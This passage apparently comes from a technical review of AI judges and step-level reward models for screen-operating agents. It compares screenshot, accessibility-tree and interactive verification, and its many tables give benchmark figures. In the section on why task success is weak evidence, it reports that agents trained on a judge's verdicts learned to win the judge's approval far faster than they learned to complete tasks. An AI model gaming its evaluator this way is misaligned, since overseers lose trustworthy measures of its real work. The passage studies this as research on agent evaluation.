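| Judge's model | Measure | Standard judge | *GUI-PRA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Accuracy | 58.45% | 59.13% |
| Qwen3-VL | Accuracy | 63.24% | 64.30% |
| Qwen3-VL | F1 | 69.10% | 67.90% |

Accuracy rose by only 0.68 points with the older model and 1.06 with the newer one. The newer model's F1 fell by 1.2 points even though its accuracy rose, which can happen because F1 ignores true negatives.

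The figures even allow a rough reconstruction of what changed. Let e be the share of wrong verdicts, which is 1 minus the accuracy. Since F1 = 2TP / (2TP + e) when TP is also a share of all verdicts,

TP = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

This gives true positives as 41.1% of verdicts for the standard judge and 37.8% for *GUI-PRA*. True negatives make up the rest of the accuracy, rising from 22.1% to 26.5%. If correct actions are the positives, *GUI-PRA* is stricter, catching about four more flawed actions per 100 verdicts but wrongly rejecting about three more good ones.

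A stricter judge is useful before the agent sends an email, but it does harm when every rejection stops the agent from taking a useful step. Any improvement is much smaller than it appears from the success rates.

One possible explanation is that best-of-N selection only requires the judge to score the best candidate highest, even if its verdicts on individual candidates are wrong. If it scores two good taps 6 and 9, or two bad ones 1 and 4, the ranking can help the agent even when a simple approval or rejection would be the same for both. A few better choices at decisive steps could also make whole tasks succeed while hardly changing the average accuracy. Chance is another possible explanation, given the size of the AndroidWorld test.

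### Poor criteria and silent tool errors

A judge can inspect the screen perfectly and still apply the wrong rule. The 2025 appendix contains an example in which the user wanted to know how many items were on a to-do list. The agent opened the right list, which showed the number. For two steps in a row, the judge gave a perfect 10 both to answering "3" and to declaring the task complete without answering. At the third step it lowered the score for ending early, and the agent gave its answer. Xiong and colleagues present this as self-correction, which it is, but the judge had endorsed a failure twice. It needed to recognise that the task wasn't complete until the user had an answer, and reading the screen more carefully would not have helped with that.

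Written criteria should prevent such mistakes, but they can also cause new ones. For example, the principle that a filled-in form is not a saved form is right for most tasks but wrong for the AndroidWorld task in which the user forbids saving. A judge that applied it there would find the Save button, confirm that it is active and approve the tap. The verdict would be wrong even though every tool worked properly, because the judge would have checked whether the form could be saved instead of whether the user wanted it saved.

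To guard against this, the 2026 scoring prompt requires the judge to first list every explicit constraint in the user's instruction and to give no more than 3 points to an action that violates one. This protects against a bad criterion only if the judge understands the constraint correctly.

Tool errors are harder to notice because the output looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Lu and colleagues describe a three-dot menu icon that OmniParser labelled as a loading indicator. The captioner received only the cropped icon, and three dots can mean either. A judge that relied on the label might conclude that the app was still loading and reject a correct tap.

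In another case, the text recogniser didn't find the link "MORE" separately and included it in a larger box of text whose centre was outside the link. An agent that clicked the centre of the box would miss the link, and a judge with the same list of boxes could approve the click because it fell inside a box containing the right word. A judge is less likely to share the agent's errors if it uses a different tool to locate elements.

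The detector can also miss an element. If it misses the Save button, the list will have no entry for it, and the judge may conclude that the screen has no such button.

A pointing tool can make the opposite mistake and find something that isn't there. Deitke and colleagues included examples of absent items in their training data to teach their model to handle them. Clark and colleagues had their model point by selecting an image token, which could bring the problem back because the model had to choose a token even if none matched well. They added an option to stop pointing, and without it the share of video answers with far too many points rose from 3.6% to 10.3%. Benchmark scores may not reveal this weakness, because Clark and colleagues forced several of the models in their interface tests to give exactly one point.

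If the Point tool can't find Save and marks Cancel instead, the judge sees a clear red star on the wrong button. The tool returns no confidence estimate, and the 2026 prompt presents the tool results as helpful information without telling the judge to check them. The judge still has the original screenshot and could also compare the star with OmniParser's list. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. In the 2025 version, though, that comparison uses up both tool calls, so the judge has to settle the disagreement by looking at the same screenshot again.

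## What screenshots leave out and how else the state can be checked

A zoom tool can't reveal anything that the app hasn't drawn. Suppose the agent taps Save, the form closes and the new name appears in the contact list. A judge that read every screenshot perfectly would approve the tap, but the app may still be waiting to upload the contact to the user's account, and the upload may fail an hour later.

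### State that the screen doesn't show

| Part of the state | Invented example | Where a judge could look |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaved data | A document has edits that exist only in memory | The file on disk |
| Content off screen | The new contact is 40 names further down the list | The accessibility tree, or the list after scrolling |
| Background changes | A download fails in a browser tab that isn't open | The other tab |
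| Properties of a control | A text field looks normal but doesn't have the keyboard focus | The accessibility tree |

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to take two photos. The screenshots don't show whether the phone stored both photos, so even a human reviewer couldn't reliably tell whether the agent had finished.

The screen can also change between the screenshot and the tap. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chose the right coordinates for a cinema in a list. While the model was still working, the app inserted an AI-generated answer that pushed the list down, so the tap landed on a different item. A judge that compared the coordinates with the earlier screenshot would have approved the tap.

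Some properties of a control may not be visible even in an up-to-date screenshot. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), who present *TACTILE*, a set of tools for desktop agents, point out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button. A screenshot also usually doesn't show which control has the focus. Apps often indicate these properties with a grey label or a blinking cursor, but a judge can miss these signs, or there may be none. If typed text doesn't appear, the focus may have been elsewhere or the app may not have responded, and both failures can look the same.

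Screenshots also leave out commands inside closed menus. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) use "hidden operation blindness" to mean an agent's failure to find an operation that isn't visible until the agent opens a menu or uses a shortcut. One agent was supposed to create a folder but only pressed a shortcut that shows or hides the bookmarks bar.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the rate of this failure was 67.1% on OSWorld and 8.0% on a set of web tasks, where pages usually show their controls directly. On OSWorld, the rates were higher for misreading the visible screen (73.1%) and for misunderstanding the task or its progress (82.6%), although Choi and colleagues call this failure the dominant one. A language model assigned these labels, and one run can have several.

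These are the agent's errors, but a judge that receives the same screenshot can't see the closed menu either, so it may not realise that a better action exists. More screenshots don't necessarily help. When Choi and colleagues gave the agent full screenshots from earlier runs, it misread the current screen slightly less often, but hidden operation blindness rose to 78.8%. They suggest that irrelevant parts of the images distracted it.

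### Screen content as text

An accessibility tree may record whether a control is enabled, focused, selected or expanded, so a judge could use it after an action to see that a checkbox is now selected or a field has a new value. Liu and colleagues warn that real trees are often incomplete, noisy, out of date or misleading, and that drawing canvases and remote desktops may need visual control instead. An outdated tree is a particular problem after an action because it may still list a form that has closed.

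The tools use the accessibility tree first, then recognised text, then the image. The coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks with them, compared with 41.1% without them. The gain was about 10 percentage points in apps that exposed useful accessibility data and 5.6 points in apps that didn't. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because it measures how well an agent completes tasks.

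Researchers have compared text with images as input for judges since at least 2024, when Pan, Zhang and colleagues published *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. Their judge received the final screen as either a screenshot or a caption. Lù and colleagues report that the paper's best judge agreed with WebArena's own scripts on 80.6% of runs. They later rebuilt both versions with GPT-4o and compared the verdicts with expert labels. F1 was 69.7% with captions and 69.5% with images, so using captions did not measurably reduce the judge's accuracy.

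They also built a simpler judge that received either the accessibility tree or the screenshot of the final page. The table gives its results on whole tasks, where a positive is a successful run.

| Judge's model | Precision, tree | Precision, screenshot | Recall, tree | Recall, screenshot | F1, tree | F1, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 75.9% | 73.7% |
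| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% | 75.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 70.8% |

For whole-task verdicts on websites, text did as well as images or slightly better. All four models had a higher F1 with the tree, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Three of the four had slightly higher precision with the screenshot, and precision matters when developers use the approved runs as training examples. Screenshots had no clear advantage even on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks that require visual reasoning, where three of the four models had higher precision with the tree.

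Lù and colleagues also tried giving the GPT-4o mini judge both forms of the page, or neither. They asked the judge whether the task had succeeded and whether the agent had got stuck in a loop.

| Final page supplied as | F1 for success | Recall for loops | F1 for loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% | 59.1% | 67.3% |
| Tree | 71.7% | 46.4% | 58.3% |
| Screenshot | 70.8% | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| Both | 70.6% | 16.8% | 28.4% |

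Giving the judge the page in either form raised its F1 for success by 4 to 5 points, but giving it both forms was no better than one. The judge found far fewer loops when it had a screenshot, apparently because it paid less attention to the list of actions. Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts the judge. Newer models may be less prone to this than GPT-4o mini.

The final page reveals little about a no-op in the middle of a run. *Web-Shepherd* (2025), which presents a process reward model for web agents, is more relevant because it tests scores for single steps. It compares text alone with text plus an image and finds, contrary to expectations, that adding the image didn't always help and sometimes made the scores worse. With GPT-4o as the judge, the image notably improved accuracy over whole runs on only one part of Mind2Web. The paper suggests that a second kind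 of input can add ambiguity and noise.

### Judges that act in the software

Scripts like OSWorld's can check hidden state directly, but developers have to write one for each task, and the scripts can be too strict. Lù and colleagues found that the official scripts of several web benchmarks had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One script accepted the answer "Acadia National Park" but would reject a full sentence containing that name.

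A judge can also look inside the app the way a person would. In the system built by Dai and colleagues, this happens after the agent has finished:

1. GPT-4o works out what should now be true and writes a small checking task. For the two photos, the task is to retrieve the newly taken pictures, and the expected result is two of them in the gallery.
2. A second agent performs the checking task on the phone.
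3. This agent summarises both the original run and its own check as short claims.
4. GPT-4o determines whether the claims confirm or contradict each other, discards irrelevant ones and gives a verdict on the whole task.

Checking whether a task was done is usually easier than doing it. On three phone benchmarks, the same agent completed 64–67% of the checking tasks but only 28–54% of the original ones, and checking took about half as many steps. About a third of the checks still failed, leaving the judge with weaker evidence in those cases. Dai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.7% on more than 3,000 runs, and improve on earlier judges by up to 5.3% in accuracy and 19.4% in F1.

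They also calculate what a judge's accuracy is worth to an agent that can try again. If p is the agent's success rate, c is the judge's accuracy and N is the number of attempts, the final success rate is

P = (pc / q) × [1 − (1 − q)^N] + p(1 − q)^N

where q = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) is the chance that the judge approves a run. For an agent that succeeds half the time and has three attempts, P is 76% with an 80% accurate judge and 85% with a 90% accurate one. The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures and that its errors are independent. Hidden state can break both assumptions. If every attempt ends with the same invisible failure, the judge approves the first one and the agent never tries again.

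*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges better when it can act than when it has only the record of a run. It contains 516 recorded runs on 155 tasks in web search, files and databases, and office software. The 104 office software runs come from OSWorld and involve slides, documents and spreadsheets.

For each of these runs, the system starts a separate virtual machine and repeats the agent's recorded actions to restore the state the agent left the software in. The judge can then open any recorded step, click in the live application and read the result before it gives its verdict. In one run, the agent had to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The judge read from the accessibility tree that the picture had moved from horizontal position 364 to 930. It clicked the picture to confirm that it was the right object, checked that this was slide 2 and approved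 the run.

The table gives F1 for the same models with and without tools, again on whole tasks and averaged over three trials.

| Tasks | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 45.1% | 76.3% | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Documents | 48.4% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4% | 81.9% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| Average of the three | 52.6% | 76.8% | 66.1% | 80.5% |
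| All tasks in the benchmark | 59.0% | 72.4% | 64.5% | 77.3% |

Across the whole benchmark, the tools raised F1 by about 0.13 for both models. Shi and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.72, but this is GPT-5-mini's result, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 0.77. On the graphical tasks alone, the average gain was 24 points for GPT-5-mini and 14 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The gains on graphical tasks are less certain for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose confidence intervals with and without tools overlap in all three categories, than for GPT-5-mini, whose intervals don't overlap in any. A stronger model can also make up for much of the difference, since Gemini 3 Pro averaged 74.2% on the same tasks without tools. The judge is given the ability to click in the application and the ability to open recorded steps together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one helps.

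A higher F1 also doesn't necessarily mean the judge catches more failures. On slides, GPT-5-mini rejected 67% of successful runs without tools and 29% with them, but the share of failed runs it approved hardly changed, from 14% to 16%. On spreadsheets, that share fell from 37% to 9%. A developer whose judge has been approving failed saves would want this kind of improvement.

DeepSeek-V3.2's remaining mistakes on graphical tasks came most often from misinterpreting what a tool returned. The best input depended on the application. In tests with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, screenshots alone did best on documents, the tree and screenshot together did best on spreadsheets, and the tree alone did about as well as the combination on slides.

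### Choosing what to check

Access to the live software doesn't help much if the judge checks the wrong things. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires notes on every slide. A single slide without notes proves that the agent failed, so a judge should look for one and stop once it finds one. GPT-5.4 instead requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict.

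Wang and colleagues' judge first lists conditions and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the recording isn't enough for a verdict, the judge sends the unresolved conditions to a second model, the probe, which inspects the live software and reports back. The judge can request this up to twice. In training, it earned a reward for a correct verdict, and a higher one if it hadn't used the probe. The penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if it had skipped the probe.

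The following judges all use the same 4B model. The figures show how often their whole-task verdicts agreed with those of the benchmarks' scripts.

| Judge | Acts in the software? | OSWorld | Average of desktop, phone and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | No | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| VAGEN | Yes | 65.3% | 64.0% |
| *VeriCUA*, prompt only | Yes | 73.7% | 69.6% |
| *VeriCUA*, trained | Yes | 82.0% | 74.1% |

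VAGEN comes from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which reports that combining the recording with interaction makes verdicts significantly more accurate. In this test, though, it did slightly worse than ZeroGUI, which only looks at screenshots. ZeroGUI had some advantage because each of its verdicts was a majority of four, and a 4B model may be too weak to use VAGEN's tools well. Even so, the result shows that letting a judge act does not guarantee a better verdict.

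Training the judge on OSWorld helped most on OSWorld itself and added only 1.25 points on the web tasks. A bigger model didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.4, using the same procedure without that training, matched the trained 4B judge on OSWorld but averaged only 68.1% overall.

### When checking changes the state

A judge that acts in the software can change the state it is checking. Suppose the app ignored the agent's tap on Save, and the judge leaves the form to search the contact list. Some apps save the form automatically at that point, so the judge finds the contact and approves a tap that did nothing. Other apps discard the form, so the judge correctly finds that the contact wasn't saved, but the agent loses a draft that a second tap could have saved. If the user wanted the contact to remain an unsaved draft, either outcome would ruin the task.

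Even a small check can change the state it is meant to verify. The judge in *AJ-Bench* clicked the picture whose position it was verifying, and a slight drag during the click would have moved the picture.

Wang and colleagues tell their probe to inspect the software without completing or repairing the agent's task. They also record the correct outcome before the probe starts, so its actions can't affect the label. But the probe may not follow the instruction perfectly, and a second round of checks begins in whatever state the first left.

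A safer approach is to check a copy of the state. Shi and colleagues create one by repeating the agent's actions, and Dai and colleagues can do the same on several simulated phones at once. But repeating the actions doesn't always lead to the same state, and copies can differ even when their screenshots are identical, for example when one has unsaved edits. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks that ended in the same state each time, and Wang and colleagues kept only runs with a stable outcome over six repetitions, so their results apply to cases where copying works.

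Nguyen and colleagues previewed actions by restoring a saved virtual machine. This avoids repeating anything, but it can't undo effects outside the machine.

Checking single steps this way would be harder than checking whole tasks. After a finished task, the system can discard the software the judge has touched, but after a single step the agent needs it back unchanged. The checks would also take a long time. Dai and colleagues report an average of about six steps per check, so verifying each of 20 actions would take about 120 more steps. None of these acting judges gives a separate verdict on every action, so their gains don't show that step-level accuracy improved.

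### Judging from the recording

With many commercial apps, a judge has no access to internal data, and interacting with the app could cost money or send messages to strangers. Sui and colleagues argue that a judge can still assess the agent well from the recording alone. Their benchmark has 350 tasks in 94 closed-source Android apps, and their judge, GRADE, never interacts with the app. It receives all the screenshots and any available accessibility data, so it isn't purely visual.

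GRADE also receives written guidelines for each task. These list the operations the agent has to perform, the constraints it has to satisfy, the required quality of any output, and actions to avoid, such as making a payment when the user only asked for a preview. The judge goes through the recording step by step, notes relevant facts, and then compares its notes with the guidelines. The notes can preserve evidence that an inspection of the final state would miss, such as a price visible on one screen halfway through.

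On 879 runs, GRADE's whole-task verdicts matched carefully reviewed human labels 87.37% of the time. Only 213 of those runs were successful, so a judge that rejected every run would have matched the labels 75.8% of the time.

| | GRADE approved | GRADE rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 188 | 25 |
| Failed runs | 86 | 580 |

GRADE recognised 88% of the successes and 87% of the failures. But because failures were so common, nearly a third of the runs it approved had failed. It also diagnoses individual steps, but these figures don't measure how accurate those diagnoses are.

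On 100 visually ambiguous runs, GRADE's agreement with the expert labels fell to 73%. This was still higher than the 56–67% agreement of five people without special training who had the guidelines. The guidelines made almost no difference to GRADE on these runs, since it scored 72% without them.

The model behind the judge mattered much more. The main result used Gemini 3 Pro. With GPT-4o instead, the same procedure approved 279 of the 666 failed runs, mostly because the model missed a small error visible in the recording, such as a wrong item. Failures that the recording doesn't show are harder to count, because human reviewers using the same recording could miss them too, and the judge would then be scored as correct for agreeing with them.

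## How much grounding improves step-level verdicts

In the invented example of 100 "tap Save" steps, seeing the screen after the tap raised a judge's best possible accuracy from 86% to 96%. Only an experiment can show how much of that gain a real judge achieves.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test has one judge assess the same steps with and without the visual evidence, and compares both sets of verdicts with human labels. The model, prompt and transcript text have to stay the same, because a better prompt or a larger model could otherwise explain any improvement. Ideally, a third run would add only the screenshot from before the action, to show how much the later screenshot contributes.

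The measured benefit of grounding also depends on which steps are tested and how they are labeled. If most of the errors are bad plans, a judge can find them in the text, and the images will seem useless. The labels should be based on more than the screenshots, since annotators can miss the same things the judge does.

None of the studies discussed here does all of this for single steps. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable design for whole tasks, which lets researchers independently change the number of screenshots, their resolution, the interface text and the agent's reasoning. But the judge always receives between 3 and 192 screenshots, so the design includes no text-only judge.

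Comparing finished systems is a poor way to measure how much screenshots help. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 932 runs in e-commerce software. Accuracy was 90.5% for a judge that selects key screenshots and 95.8% for the paper's own judge, which divides the run into subtasks and examines the screenshots of each. Two other judges, which both add only the final screenshot to the text, scored 65.0% and 84.4%. Since these two differ by 19 points despite using the same kind of visual evidence, the differences between the others may also have little to do with images.

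### Three sets of labelled steps

Three benchmarks have human labels for single actions on a screen.

| | *CUARewardBench* | OS-Critic Bench | CUAStepBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Labelled steps | 346 | 738 | 5,634 |
| Source | Runs by seven agents on OSWorld | Actions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed for recorded phone, web and desktop screens | 278 runs in 177 phone, web and desktop applications |
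| Executed? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steps chosen | Key steps only | One proposal per screenshot | Every step |
| Labelled by | Expert annotators | Human experts | Human annotators |
| Correct steps | 52.6% | About 52% | About 91% |

The annotators of *CUARewardBench* looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that seemed reasonable. This makes the benchmark a promising test of text-only judges, although its steps are not typical of ordinary runs. All the published judges see screenshots.

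Most of the published scores come from two prompts. The OpenCUA-Reflector prompt shows the judge the run up to the step it is judging, and the SE-WSM prompt shows it the whole run. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Bad actions rejected, of 164 | Good actions rejected, of 182 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| GLM-4.5V, OpenCUA-Reflector | 73 | 20 | 67.9% |
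| GPT-5, OpenCUA-Reflector | 101 | 14 | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, SE-WSM | 141 | 64 | 74.9% |

When given the whole run, GPT-5 rejects 40 more bad actions but also 50 more good ones. The later screenshots may be part of the reason, but the SE-WSM prompt also requires the judge to identify redundant steps and the first error and to suggest a correction, which could make any judge stricter.

The benchmark paper also combined three verdicts from two models and accepted a result only if all three agreed. About 82% of the approvals and 85% of the rejections were then right, but the three verdicts agreed on fewer than half of the steps. A developer who can collect more runs may be willing to discard the other steps, but this doesn't work for an agent that needs a verdict before it deletes a file.

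An analysis of 53 whole-task verdicts that GLM-4.5V got wrong gives some idea of what better visual evidence could fix. Faulty reasoning caused 36% of the errors, misread screenshots 30%, misunderstood actions 17% and missing knowledge of the software 15%. The screenshots lacked the necessary evidence in only one case, where the judge needed to know the size of a compressed image file.

For OS-Critic Bench, Wu and colleagues had experts label proposed actions and accept any that advanced the task, even if it differed from the recorded action. Nobody executed the proposed actions, so the benchmark can't test comparisons of the screen before and after an action. The share of correct actions in the table follows from the error rates Lee and colleagues report for their critic.

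Wu and colleagues gave every judge the current screenshot. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 68.2%, followed by their own OS-Oracle-7B at 68.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.6%. The F1 scores are less informative because they treat correct actions as the positives, so a judge that approved every action would score about 68%, about the same as GPT-5's 67.9%. OS-Oracle-7B's F1 score was higher, at 72.8%, but Lee and colleagues point out that the test steps come from the same data sources as its training examples. Lee and colleagues' own critic did not have that advantage and was still more accurate on the web steps, at 65.6% against OS-Oracle-7B's 62.2%.

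Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench from runs that were hard to judge, keeping the tasks on which an early version of their judge, SeekJudge, was unsure of the outcome. An annotator checked each label twice, and the coding agent Codex flagged 51 labels as suspicious. Two annotators then corrected 12 of these and discarded 7 cases on which they still disagreed.

The judges' F1 scores for detecting erroneous steps are low. SeekJudge reached 45.7% with two large models and 38.0% with a single 9B model. CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once, reached 37.9% with GPT-5-mini. OS-Themis reached 15.5%, slightly less than the 16% or so that a judge would get by flagging every step. CUAJudge and OS-Themis don't normally judge individual steps, so Wan and colleagues had to add a prompt for it.

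Anyone could run a fair test on these benchmarks by withholding the screenshots, but their main scores compare only judges that use images. The benchmarks also reduce each label to correct or incorrect. *Beyond Binary* (2026) criticises this and sorts actions into optimal, suboptimal, distractor and unrelated. Such a scale could show whether a judge rates a tap just beside Save above a tap on an unrelated icon.

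### Changing what SeekJudge sees

Wan and colleagues come closest to a fair test when they remove parts of SeekJudge. The model that gives the final verdict never receives an image. It reads a written timeline, which other models prepare from the screenshots:

- One model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and describes the change.
- Another looks at the earlier screenshot and names the element at the action's coordinates.
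- If the timeline isn't enough, the judge can choose a screenshot and ask a third model a specific question about it. It can do this for up to eight rounds.

The models and the labelled steps stay the same throughout the following comparison.

| Describes changes | Names the element | Answers questions | F1 on error steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 45.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 38.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 40.1% |
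| No | Yes | No | 34.3% |

Adding the descriptions of changes raises F1 by 4.4 points, from 34.3% to 38.7%. This is the best evidence here that before-and-after comparisons improve step verdicts. The questions add another 7 points, but they also give the judge more rounds of reasoning, so the images may not account for the whole gain. Naming the element at the coordinates lowers F1 by 1.4 points. Perhaps the name adds little because the description of the change already shows where a tap landed.

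Every version still uses images somewhere, so the table doesn't show what a text-only judge would score. The benchmark consists of runs that an earlier SeekJudge found ambiguous, so the gains could differ on ordinary runs.

The questions may work well because each concerns a single image. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues took 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to tell whether the task had succeeded. They gave CUAJudge that screenshot, then added others from the same run. F1 fell from 68% to 61%, and the judge approved more failed runs. Adding the same number of noise images didn't lower F1, so the longer input was not the problem. The experiment tested whole-task verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but it shows that extra screenshots can make a judge worse.

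*OSReward* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between text and images for whole-task judges. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts, three times as many as any change to the visual input. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Much of the useful text is therefore the record of actions, such as what the agent typed, which the last few screenshots may not show. The judges still had screenshots when the text was removed, so the finding doesn't mean that images are unnecessary.

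For proposed actions, *Bel* (2026) has a more direct comparison. Its judge scores each candidate separately, and the agent changes its first choice only if that choice scores poorly and another candidate is clearly ahead. The judge sees each proposed click marked on its own copy of the screenshot. Averaged over six test sets with a small agent, GUI-R1-3B, describing the action only in text kept a small part of the gain, a screenshot with bare coordinates kept more, and only the drawn mark gave the full gain. This supports Lee and colleagues' use of markers. But these gains are in how often the agent takes the right step, and the judge's verdicts could have improved by more or less than that.

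### Better verdicts from the same screenshots

Shang and colleagues published adaptive-group process rewards in October 2026 and tested them on CUARewardBench and CUAStepBench. Their judge first uses the agent's responses to divide the run into groups of actions with the same subgoal, such as filling in a form. It then uses the screenshots to score each action within its group, scores the group, and revises the group scores based on the whole run.

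On *CUARewardBench*, Shang and colleagues multiplied each action's score by its group's score and used 0.4 as the cut-off for counting the action as correct. A useful, completed tap with a score of 0.8 therefore counts as incorrect if its group's score is only 0.4, because the product is 0.32.

| Judge built on Qwen3.6-27B | Bad actions rejected, of 164 | Good actions rejected, of 182 | Accuracy |
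|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-Reflector prompt | 60 | 9 | 67.3% |
| SE-WSM prompt | 118 | 55 | 70.8% |
| Adaptive groups | 121 | 22 | 81.3% |

The same model gains 10.5 points over the better of the two prompts and beats GPT-5's 77.7%, judging about 12 more steps correctly. All these judges see screenshots, so better vision can't explain the gain. When Shang and colleagues put all actions in one group, accuracy fell to 75.7%, and with fixed windows of five screenshots it fell to 73.7%. In a separate test, adding screenshots to the grouping stage lowered accuracy to 80.4%, a drop of only three steps, so there is no evidence here that images help with grouping.

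The comparison with SeekJudge on CUAStepBench is less clear. With Qwen3.6-27B behind both judges, F1 was 39.9% for adaptive groups and 36.3% for SeekJudge. The percentages translate into very different behaviour if the benchmark has exactly 500 errors among its 5,634 steps:

| Judge built on Qwen3.6-27B | Errors caught, of 500 | Correct steps flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 154 | About 200 | 44.0% | 30.8% |
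| Adaptive groups | 286 | About 650 | 30.6% | 57.2% |

Adaptive groups catch 132 more errors but flag about 450 additional correct steps. That might be worthwhile for a developer who reviews flagged steps by hand, but an agent that had to stop at each one would lose a lot of time. The reported lead also depends on which versions are compared. Shang and colleagues compare their result with SeekJudge-9B at 38.1% but omit the SeekJudge version with two large models, which Wan and colleagues had reported at 45.7%.

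Shang and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three OSWorld applications. Averaged over three runs, its success rate was 22.6% before training, 30.4% with rewards for the final result only, 31.4% with SeekJudge's step rewards added, and 34.5% with step rewards from their own judge added instead. Their judge produced the better agent even though it raised more false alarms than SeekJudge on CUAStepBench.

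All of these results come from models behind the best available in October 2026. *CUARewardBench* originally tested models from the Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.5V generation, and the strongest general models with scores on OS-Critic Bench are from 2025. The newest models with step scores here are Qwen3.6-27B and the pair behind the best SeekJudge result, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash. GPT-5.5 appears on CUAStepBench, but only with whole-task verdicts. Screenshots may help newer models more than these results show, because those models may read small details better, or less, because they may infer more from the transcript.

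### Why task success is weak evidence

Many studies report how often the agent completes its tasks but not how accurate the judge is. An example of best-of-N selection with two candidates shows how much these two measures can differ.

Suppose an agent proposes two actions at each of 100 decisions. Both are right in 60 cases, exactly one is right in 25, and both are wrong in 15. The judge gives a verdict on all 200 actions. If the judge approves only one action in a pair, the harness executes that one. If the verdicts are the same, the harness executes either one.

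| Judge | Its mistakes | Verdict accuracy | Right action executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reverses the verdicts in 10 of the 25 mixed pairs; approves both actions in the 15 wrong pairs | 75% | 75 of 100 |
| B | Reverses the verdicts in 10 of the 25 mixed pairs | 90% | 75 of 100 |
| C | Approves both actions in the 15 wrong pairs | 85% | 85 of 100 |

Judge B is much more accurate than Judge A, but the agent does no better with it, because B's extra correct verdicts are all on pairs in which neither action is right. Judge C is less accurate than B but helps the agent more. With these candidates, no judge can lead the agent to more than 85 right actions.

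Retries can raise success without any improvement in the verdicts. Suppose a tap on Save works 70% of the time and a second tap does no harm. A judge that always rejects the first tap is wrong in 70% of cases, but each rejection makes the agent tap again. If the two taps are independent, the agent succeeds in 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of cases, the same rate as with a perfect judge.

A judge can also beat a trivial baseline on a benchmark and still harm the agent. GPT-4o's accuracy on OS-Critic Bench was 62.2%, well above the roughly 52% from approving every action. But when Wu and colleagues let it reject the actions of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with up to three attempts per step, it tended to lower the agent's success rate, while OS-Oracle-7B raised it.

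During training, the result also depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. Wan and colleagues rewarded a run for its average step score by default, and also tried adding each step's own score as a reward for that step. With the same judge, this addition changed the agent's success rate by −10.0 to +10.3 points, depending on the agent and the application, with no consistent gain.

Success also has to be measured independently of the judge, because an agent can learn to satisfy its judge much faster than it learns to complete the tasks. When Wan and colleagues trained an agent with CUAJudge's verdicts as the reward, the judge's approval rate rose by 30.1 points, but the success rate measured by OSWorld's scripts rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

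### GUI-Shepherd in training and in selection

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used one kind of judge for both purposes. The judge was trained on 52,000 phone actions that people had labeled, half of the actions right and half wrong, with explanations written by GPT-4o. It receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the action, but it doesn't receive the next screenshot even in training, when one is available.

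| How the agent uses the judge | Success rate on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| No judge | 32.8% |
| Selection among three candidates | 37.9% |
| Training with a reward for the final result only | 37.0% |
| Training with GUI-Shepherd's step rewards | 40.5% |

Selection adds 5.1 points and training adds 7.7. But training with only the final result adds 4.2 points, so the step rewards account for the remaining 3.5, or about four of the benchmark's 116 tasks. Half of the judge's training examples came from the AndroidWorld environment, so the judge may be more useful there than on unfamiliar apps.

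Chen and colleagues also used AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, to test action selection without a separate judge. The agent proposed three actions and ranked them by the probability it assigned to each.

| Selection method | Right type of action | Exactly the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first choice | 77.4% | 62.3% |
| Agent ranks three candidates itself | 80.8% | 64.8% |
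| GUI-Shepherd ranks three candidates | 81.1% | 65.2% |

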